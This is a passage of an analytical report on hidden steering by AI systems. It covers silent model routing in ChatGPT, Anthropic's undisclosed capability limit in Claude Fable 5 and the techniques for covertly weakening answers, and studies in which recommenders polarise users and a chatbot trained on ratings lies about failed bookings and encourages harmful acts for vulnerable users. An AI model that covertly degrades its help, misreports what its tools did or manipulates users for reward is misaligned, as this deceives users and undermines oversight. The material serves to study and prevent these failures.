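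These rates don't measure how much customers lost, since taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better. Another experiment suggests they could lose a lot. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of 3, the total benefit to customers in one restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposal to arrive was more often a bad one. If agents in real markets behave this way, a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving its offer, and a platform that relays the messages could influence which businesses are chosen by delaying some messages for a second.

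The order of search results made little difference to the leading models that Bansal and colleagues tested. When shown three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The position model accounts for both this result and the agent that never left page 1 of 88. An agent can look at every place in a list of three, but it never looks at most of the places in a list of 2,112.

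No direct replication of the first-proposal test appears to exist. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), which also comes from the Magentic researchers, restates the result. Kireyev and Li and colleagues tested how newer models respond to the order and prominence of listings, but in that setting all the options already exist when the agent starts looking. An agent that carefully compares two hotels on one page may still accept the first offer that arrives in its inbox. Newer models seem harder to steer in general. In *CAVEAT*'s smaller shop, with all eight kinds of steering on and reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 52% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90% of the time. It is still unclear whether newer models also wait for a second offer.

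### Quality of the service

A system can also give people different versions of what they asked for. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages were going to a different AI model from the one they had selected. OpenAI already used a router, software that chose between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model depending on the conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI had said that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked.

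TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that people who wanted to stay with GPT-4o or GPT-5, many of them paying customers, couldn't stop ChatGPT from switching them to another model or easily tell when it did. One complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". According to The Decoder, users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that handled some of the messages.

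Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a safety router for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the router switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. The Decoder noted that "sensitive and emotional" covers much more than the acute distress described in the original announcement.

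OpenAI had therefore disclosed that it might switch models, but it didn't tell users when a switch happened unless they asked. Users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask about it. They also have to ask at the right time, because the router works message by message and might send a question about an odd reply to a different model from the one that wrote the reply.

It isn't obvious that this was a silent limit, which requires a drop in quality or range. OpenAI presented the substitute models as better suited to these conversations. For a user who preferred GPT-4o's manner, the change was a loss, and OpenAI had overridden an explicit choice. The two sides disagreed about what a good answer to a distressed person looks like, and a capability test wouldn't settle that. (The hidden limit in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a separate case.)

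The arrangement soon changed. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) states that sensitive conversations begun on the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model would go to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to its model release notes (OpenAI, 2026). By March the menu offered Plus subscribers three modes, Instant, Thinking and Pro, in place of named models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* explains that ChatGPT now more often decided which model answered, and that users who reached a usage limit might also get a different model without explicit notice. Users could turn off automatic switching, but the control was in a settings menu that most people never open. The article doesn't make clear whether doing so also stopped safety routing.

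OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) now state which model each plan uses. Since October 2026, ordinary chats have used GPT-6 Sol on paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans, while the Pro reasoning option uses the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. This discloses the policy fairly precisely, since users can look up which model should be answering. The entries for late September and October don't mention safety routing or a notice for individual messages, so they don't show whether users now learn of a switch when it happens.

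### How this differs from timing

A prompt to walk or a five-second countdown has an effect only if someone reacts to it, but control of access can change an outcome without influencing what the person thinks. A patient in an overbooked slot waits longer whatever she believes or decides, and Ana gets the £8 trip even though she would have accepted either job. Ordering a list falls in between, because people still choose, but the order can change their choice without changing their opinion of anything on the list.

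Delegation to AI agents extends this to decisions that people used to make themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a market in which Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents haggled for them over items from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The volunteers returned only to hand over the goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, including two in which every agent used the company's best model at the time, and did not at first tell the volunteers about the comparison. Stronger models got better deals, and the people who did worse reportedly didn't notice. Nobody manipulated their judgement during the haggling, because the agents were making the decisions. A survey of the volunteers' beliefs or a log of their clicks would not have revealed the difference, so Anthropic had to compare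 what people with different agents ended up with.

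## The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had the model give weaker help with building the most advanced AI models, without telling the user. ChatGPT users who suspected a switch to another model in September 2025 could ask which model was answering, but that question would not have revealed Fable 5's limit because the model stayed the same. Anthropic had published this policy, and it stopped hiding the limit from users within about two days.

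### What Anthropic disclosed

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations and Fable 5 to everyone. In its launch post, Anthropic says separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. The post lists three areas where this happens: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

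Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. It wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on the software that trains large language models or the design of AI chips. Unlike the other safeguards, this limit would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, had already quoted the original passage at length. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and *Behold Mythos!* reproduce parts of it in the same words.

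| | Visible fallback | Hidden limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Development of frontier AI models |
| Model that answers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, made less effective |
| Notice when it happens | Yes | No |
| Reach, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations |
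| Where Anthropic announced it | Launch post and system card | System card only |

The two estimates of reach use different units, and one session can contain many requests, so we can't simply divide one by the other. We also can't tell much from the 0.03% figure about the organisations most affected. If those organisations, 0.1% of the total, each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of all traffic, and the limit would apply to about three in ten of their requests. If they sent more than that, the share would be smaller.

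Anthropic therefore disclosed the policy but did not tell users when it was applied, so a user whose request triggered the limit saw what looked like an ordinary answer. The policy was also easy to miss. Anthropic promised in the launch post to inform users whenever a fallback occurred. It did so for the three areas listed there, but someone who read only the post could reasonably conclude that every restriction came with a notice.

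Two press reports contradict the original system card, in which Anthropic stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, researchers noticed something odd after the release and found that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, correctly traces the policy to the system card but also writes that the program would default to a less capable model. Anthropic had documented the limit in the card, so nobody had to discover it by using the model.

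### How to make a model less helpful

The card listed three methods as examples. All of them leave the same model answering, so the name on the screen stays correct.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The operator's software might add an instruction to keep the answer general, while the user sees only the message they typed. This is the simplest method, but it depends on the model following the instruction.

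Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations. (The name comes from machine learning and is separate from steering as this report defines it.) As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Engineers can record these numbers for texts that show some trait and for texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v*, associated with the trait. While the model is answering, they replace *h* with

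*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. A small value might make answers slightly less detailed, while a large one can make them incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning gives the model a small amount of extra training. Engineers leave most of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and train a small addition. In one common version, they add the product of two thin matrices to a large existing matrix. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but the product of a 4,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,000 matrix requires training only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The operator can store this addition separately and apply it only to flagged requests.

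It is hard to weaken one ability without disturbing others. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. It says the launched version showed no more apparent distress than the model without the limit. Users can't learn from that comparison how much worse their answers were, or whether the answers were only less complete or contained mistakes that someone would have to find later.

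### Why limit this help, and why hide the limit?

Anthropic's main reason for the restriction was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. In the revised card, the company says it worries about helping other developers build systems with similar risks to its own models but without comparable safeguards, though it is still uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop the people most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protect an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by preventing Claude from helping adversaries optimise their own chips.

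In the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. These judgments are consistent with limiting the model, because it could save a rival's engineers a great deal of time without replacing any of them. The case for the restriction depends on how much time the model would save them and whether those rivals are less careful than Anthropic.

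Those arguments support some kind of restriction, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept it secret. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement on X in which the company gave its reason. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

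The argument about probing is sound but limited. With a notice, someone trying to evade the classifier can see whether each attempt has worked and keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. Without one, they have to judge from the answers. Suppose Fable 5 writes a working program 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under the limit. By the usual statistical standards, someone comparing two wordings would need to try each about 80 times to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. If there were a notice, one attempt would show whether a wording had triggered the limit.

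Suppose that 250 of every million requests are aimed at frontier development. A narrow, hidden classifier flags 300 requests, the same share as Anthropic's estimate, of which 200 are correct and 100 are mistakes. A visible classifier has to cover many possible rewordings, so it flags 3,000, of which 240 are correct and 2,760 are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Anthropic's tradeoff. The hidden classifier interferes with far fewer harmless requests, but with the visible one, all 2,760 people flagged by mistake can see what happened and reword the request or use another model.

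Hiding the limit also works less well against the developers Anthropic was most worried about. A large AI company can afford to run 80 attempts at each wording, which a student generally can't. The company would still need some unrestricted answers for comparison, and these might be hard to get if the classifier caught nearly every request in the area. But a narrow classifier leaves many similar requests unrestricted, and the company could use those answers.

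Speed seems to have mattered as much as secrecy. Anthropic had made its cybersecurity safeguards visible, even though attackers want to get around them, and had tested them at length. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards generally instead of on a single request. Anthropic could have tested the frontier-development classifier in a similar way and made it visible, but it would have had to delay the release or leave help with frontier development unrestricted at first.

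### The objections

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. Critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them it won't. Willison said he was not at all keen on a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

The secrecy also affected people whose requests never triggered the limit. If Fable 5 gave a machine-learning researcher faulty training code, the researcher couldn't tell whether the fault was an ordinary mistake or a result of the limit. Telling them that the limit affected only 0.03% of traffic would not have helped much, because it covered their kind of work. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes had made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,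 worse. Hiding the limit also meant that users couldn't report false positives to Anthropic, because they didn't know about them.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available AI models, called the policy anti-science. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work at Anthropic on an AI scientist, complained that it would hold back people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The hidden limit covered a narrower field than that, but Fable 5 also openly sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a medical researcher could still lose access to the stronger model.

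Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued that the policy worked against its stated purpose. If Anthropic wanted to slow the development of more powerful AI, he wrote, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Others could then catch up, but the most advanced models would not improve. Under Anthropic's policy, the leading company kept the advantage for itself, which Howard said would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. (He opposes slowing AI development in any case.)

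Howard's proposal would pause progress at the frontier only until another developer caught up, and then that developer would have to stop too. It also addresses a different danger, since Howard was concerned about the leading company, while Anthropic was concerned about companies behind it that might take fewer precautions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode had strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't show that its safety concern was insincere, but both led to the same restriction, so outsiders could not tell from the policy which mattered more.

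Some commentators condemned the secrecy but thought Anthropic was entitled to keep competitors from using its best model to build their own. They argued that the practical alternative to a restricted Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 for everyone, since Anthropic was not going to release Mythos 5 without safeguards. If so, most users gained a better model for most of their work and lost nothing they already had. This argument defends a visible restriction well but a hidden one less well, because users could not judge whether a weakened answer from Fable 5 was better than a normal answer from Opus 4.8, or tell when they might want to switch.

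### The reversal

On Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. According to the revised card of 11 June, a flagged request about frontier development in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps now goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal by default, with a category that explains the reason, and can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Anthropic added event disclosure but kept the restriction. This met Willison's objection to the secrecy, but he had also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

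Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but it has not made clear how many more. In the revised passage, it replaced the estimate of 0.03% with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. So we can't tell from the published figures whether the visible safeguard interferes with twice or a hundred times as many requests as the hidden one.

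Later results for the other visible safeguards suggest that false positives can fall over time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. These figures are Anthropic's own and don't include a separate one for frontier development.

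### A limit built in by training

Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company said it had limited the models' gains during training in certain research skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the design of language models and optimising accelerator kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Anthropic said the models performed about as well in these areas as Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, and that the changes had not affected related abilities such as agentic coding, in which a model programs largely on its own.

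A limit of this kind applies to every request, without a classifier judging each one. A student and a rival company who ask for the same kernel get help from the same model, with the same skills. No user gets a weaker answer because a classifier misread their purpose, but everyone with a harmless reason for wanting a faster kernel also gets weaker help. Even approved users of Mythos 5.2 face the limit, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model.

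Disclosure also works differently. The training limit applies whenever anyone asks for help in these areas, so there is no separate event to announce, as with the sign in Yeung's cafeteria. A notice in the app could still be useful to someone who asks about kernels and has never heard of the policy.

Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel problems. If the limit works as described, the two should do about equally well, and a regulator and an ordinary customer should get similar results. A limit applied per request is harder to test, because the test problems might not trigger the classifier, and the model would then perform at full strength. But a comparison with Opus 5.5 can't show how good Fable 5.2 would have been without the training limit, because that would require a version trained without it, which customers don't have.

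Rewording a request is also less likely to get around a limit built in by training, provided the training left the skill undeveloped. If the training only taught the model not to display a skill it had, the right prompt might bring the skill back. Training limits are harder to undo too. Anthropic could change how it handled flagged requests to Fable 5 within days, but restoring a missing skill to Fable 5.2 would probably require more training.

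Howard's objection could apply to this limit too, if Anthropic's own researchers use models without it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated around the time of the release that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Telling customers about the limit lets them choose another model for the affected work, but it doesn't give them the help that Anthropic may keep for itself.

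## How a system learns to steer without being told to

Anthropic's staff decided to weaken Fable 5's help with AI development. But a gatekeeping system can also learn to steer people without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen whenever the system's reward depends on what people do, because changing people is one way to raise the reward.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman published an early version of this argument in 2018, which is summarised in AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020). They described a recommender as software that controls a user's access to content and gets its reward from the user's actions, and they warned of feedback loops in which it exploits and reinforces people's weaknesses. The experiments below, from 2020 to 2024, are mostly simulations, and all use much smaller systems than large companies run now.

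### A reminder that pays off tomorrow

Suppose an app sends one reminder a day and is rewarded for each click. A person clicks on a daytime reminder 30% of the time and on a night reminder only 20% of the time. But the night reminder also makes the person lose some sleep, and a tired person clicks on the next day's daytime reminder 45% of the time.

| Plan | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total |
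|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime, then daytime | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Night, then daytime | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

A system that counts only the current day's clicks sends the reminder in the daytime, while one that counts both days' clicks sends the first reminder at night. Nobody asked the system to make users tired, and tiredness isn't part of the reward. (Whether unintended steering can be manipulation is a separate question.) The system doesn't need information about sleep either. If it sometimes picks a time at random, as LinkedIn's scheduler did while collecting data, its records will show more clicks on the day after a night reminder, which is enough for it to learn to send reminders at night.

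The choice also depends on the discount factor *γ*, the weight the system gives tomorrow's clicks relative to today's. A night reminder loses 0.10 clicks today and gains 0.15 tomorrow, so the system chooses it when 0.15*γ* is more than 0.10, or when *γ* is above about 0.67. An engineer who raised *γ* from 0.6 to 0.7, perhaps to stop the app from pestering people, would switch it to night reminders without changing the definition of the reward.

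*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains how to check whether an incentive of this kind can exist. The engineer draws a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. If a path runs from the system's action to the reward through some feature of the person, the system can have an incentive to control that feature. Here the path runs from the time of the reminder to tiredness, and from tiredness to clicks, so breaking either link removes the incentive.

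### Selection can reward what training ignores

Scoring each day separately can fail to break the second link, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied systems that change their own inputs. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting, but also by making its users more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away.

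Krueger and colleagues' simplest test was a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Like sending the night reminder, cooperating gives up something now for a larger gain later. The programs were trained on the current round's reward alone, so one that worked as intended would defect.

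Simple learning programs almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Training had not taught any single copy to plan ahead, but copies that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when the programs were compared, so they survived.

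An ordinary product test could have the same effect on the reminder app. Suppose a company trains two versions on same-day clicks, and one happens to alternate night and daytime reminders. If the company runs both for two days and keeps the version with more clicks, it will tend to keep the one that tires people.

This can also go wrong without selection between copies. Krueger and colleagues also tested a single program that gave future rewards no weight and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The program seldom changed its action, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimated value for cooperating could therefore be as high as for defecting, even though switching to defection would have earned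 more in any given round.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but once accuracy passed about 60%, it also changed users' interests faster and further. Below that level, it changed them less. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were typically of one type. The researchers built in the assumption that people become more interested in whatever the service shows them, so the simulation isn't evidence that real readers do. It does show that the choice of training method can increase the change.

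### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a recommender trained this way. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Every article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, a simplified version of an effect that researchers have reported on social media.

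The recommender learned to work in three stages. It spent about a quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mostly left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The simulation gave the recommender no such way to change centrist users, and it showed them centrist articles.

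Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 15 left-wing articles still to come, the recommender gains clicks overall if that article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 2 percentage points. The recommender, which wrote none of the articles, steered the user only by choosing which source to show and when.

A cruder program earned about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever had done best. An operator would therefore have gained little from the polarising strategy, but the learning program arrived at it each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

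By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently from how it would have learned to choose if its recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. We can apply the same test to the reminder app. If night reminders didn't make people tired, the night plan would get 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 clicks and the app would choose daytime, so its choice of night depends on tiring people.

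In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared recommenders that optimized only for the current step with others that also optimized for later steps. The simulated users' tastes could drift, and some tastes made their choices easier to predict. The researchers gave each recommender three scores, with higher scores being better. These judged its recommendations by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

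| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the current step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts later steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts later steps, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that counted later steps without a penalty scores best in the first column, the measure closest to an operator's engagement figures. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It had pushed nearly everyone towards the same tastes. The recommender that counted only the current step pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where changing users' tastes would raise the recommender's score, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often it would do so in real services.

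### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Many chatbots let people rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and a company can use those ratings as a reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

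In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly when it agreed, so the model learned to encourage them.

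Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the conversations included some background on each user's character. Treating the two groups differently let it get good ratings from both, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost it good ratings from the other 98%.

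The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, and none of the main settings had more than two exchanges. A system therefore doesn't need to plan far ahead to learn to exploit people, as long as it is rewarded before the harm occurs. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. Adding safety examples barely changed the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the ticket and talked users out of booking more often. Users are less likely to notice this, because they would probably discover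 a false confirmation at the airport but may never learn that the tool was broken if they drop the trip.

These models influenced people mostly through what they wrote. The experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a language model to exploit its users. But the model couldn't delay a reply or withhold a service, so we don't know whether it would have learned to do either.

### Evidence from real people and deployed systems

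Some companies have trained systems of this kind on real users. LinkedIn did so with its notification scheduler, and Kasirzadeh and Evans noted that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. When users' habits or moods affect the reward, a system can have an incentive to influence them, but that doesn't establish that it has learned to do so. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice.

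Click records alone don't show whether a system's timing helps or harms its users. LinkedIn's users may end up less annoyed when its scheduler holds a notification back, while the reminder app leaves its users short of sleep, but both sets of records show a small loss followed by a larger gain. To tell the two cases apart, an operator would have to find out how people were doing between the loss and the gain.

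Some evidence about language models comes from real people. Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeated training on real ones would have been costly and might have raised ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which people rated a model's answers. The study found that training on such ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions. Those raters were judging answers for an experiment, so their situation differed from that of a customer relying on a therapy chatbot.

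### Shorter horizons

An operator can stop the reminder app from tiring people by crediting it only for the current day's clicks. Likewise, a news recommender that gets no credit for later clicks has no incentive to spend a quarter of a session polarising someone. This takes little effort, and the operator doesn't need to know anything about users' tastes or moods.

Training a system on short-term results alone doesn't prevent steering if the company later selects among versions on their long-run results, as the experiments with population-based training show. It also fails when steering improves results within that short period, as it did for the chatbots. A system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the far-sighted one.

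A short horizon can hurt users too. LinkedIn's long-horizon scheduler sent fewer notifications than the rule it replaced, so shortening its horizon to protect users might have interrupted them more.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a method called context swapping, which moves each learning program to a different copy of its environment at every step. If a program gives up reward to change one group of users, a different program receives the later benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the cooperation game but did not work in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news experiment, swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, then increased it. Swapping had made the recommender more accurate, and in that simulation accurate recommendations alone change users' interests.

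### Penalties for changing people

An operator could instead count future rewards but subtract a penalty when the system changes people. In the reminder example, the night plan earns only 0.05 more clicks than the daytime plan, so a penalty of more than 0.05 for a tired user would make the app choose daytime. To apply the penalty, though, the operator would have to know which users were tired.

Tastes are even harder to observe. Carroll and colleagues estimated them from users' past choices, which required an assumption about how people choose between items they like to different degrees. They rewarded their penalised recommender for showing items that users would have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. This greatly raised its scores on those two measures, as the table shows, but its score by current tastes fell by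 about 30%, to below that of the short-sighted recommender. Because the training rewarded all three measures directly, the improvement shows that the method can reach its target, but not whether the target is a good one.

The researchers also checked how well the method works when the operator has to rely on estimates of people's tastes. The recommenders ranked in the same order, but the estimates made one harmful, unpenalised recommender look much better than it was, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

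The operator also has to choose what to compare people with. A penalty for moving people away from their original tastes would discourage a music service from helping someone discover jazz. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard this choice is with an invented user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more.

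If the system scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores +100. From the third recommendation onwards, converting him gives the system a net gain. Using his initial preferences would protect him, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when he joined, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he could lose interest in them. Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

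### Ignoring gains that come from changing people

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive to steer people without saying which changes in a person are good or bad. The designers choose features of a person, such as political beliefs, that the system should not change as a means to its reward. The system then calculates the reward for each action as though those features had developed as they would under a default action. It still counts any reward the action produces in other ways.

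In the reminder example, the protected feature is tiredness and the default action is a daytime reminder. The night plan still gets 0.20 clicks on the first day, but the second day is calculated as if the person were rested, so it adds only 0.30. The night plan's total is therefore 0.50, below the daytime plan's 0.60, so the app chooses daytime.

The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary reward-maximiser would push the person into the river. Their agent values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. By the same logic, the reminder app would have no incentive to make anyone tired, but it could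 still take advantage of a parent whose baby had kept them awake.

This method doesn't prevent side effects. Suppose a night reminder got a click 35% of the time instead of 20%. The adjusted calculation would give the night plan 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, so the app would choose it based on the first day's clicks alone, and people would still lose sleep. Similarly, in the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues' objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

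The method is also difficult to use outside a simulation. The designers need a model of what affects what, including how people would have changed under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method needs, so the designers must make further assumptions. One shortcut is to freeze a model of the user's tastes, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

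Designers must also make a moral choice about which features to protect. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service. They assumed that a recommender may win people's loyalty by serving them well but shouldn't try to change what they want to read.

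## When quiet influence is wrong

Anyone who chooses which features of a person to protect, as Farquhar and colleagues did, is also deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Philosophers have mostly approached that decision by asking what manipulation is. They disagree about cases where someone steers people without telling them anything false, and an imaginary case about a slow lift illustrates the disagreement.

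A landlord owns an eight-storey block where the lift usually arrives within 20 seconds. One week the wait rises to 90 seconds, and many residents on the lower floors start taking the stairs. There are four versions of the story:

- In the secret health lift, the landlord has set the software to hold the lift back because she wants residents to get more exercise. She tells nobody.
- In the signposted lift, she does the same thing for the same reason, and a sign by the call button explains it.
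- In the profit lift, she secretly holds the lift back to save on electricity and repairs.
- In the faulty lift, a worn part causes the delay and nobody knows about it.

The wait is equally long in all four, and we can assume that the same residents end up on the stairs.

### The argument from hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. If we add a claim about timing and access, their definition produces a short argument:

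1. Influence is manipulation if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how a person decides.
2. Undisclosed control of timing or access is hidden and exploits such a weakness.
3. Therefore, undisclosed control of timing or access is manipulation.

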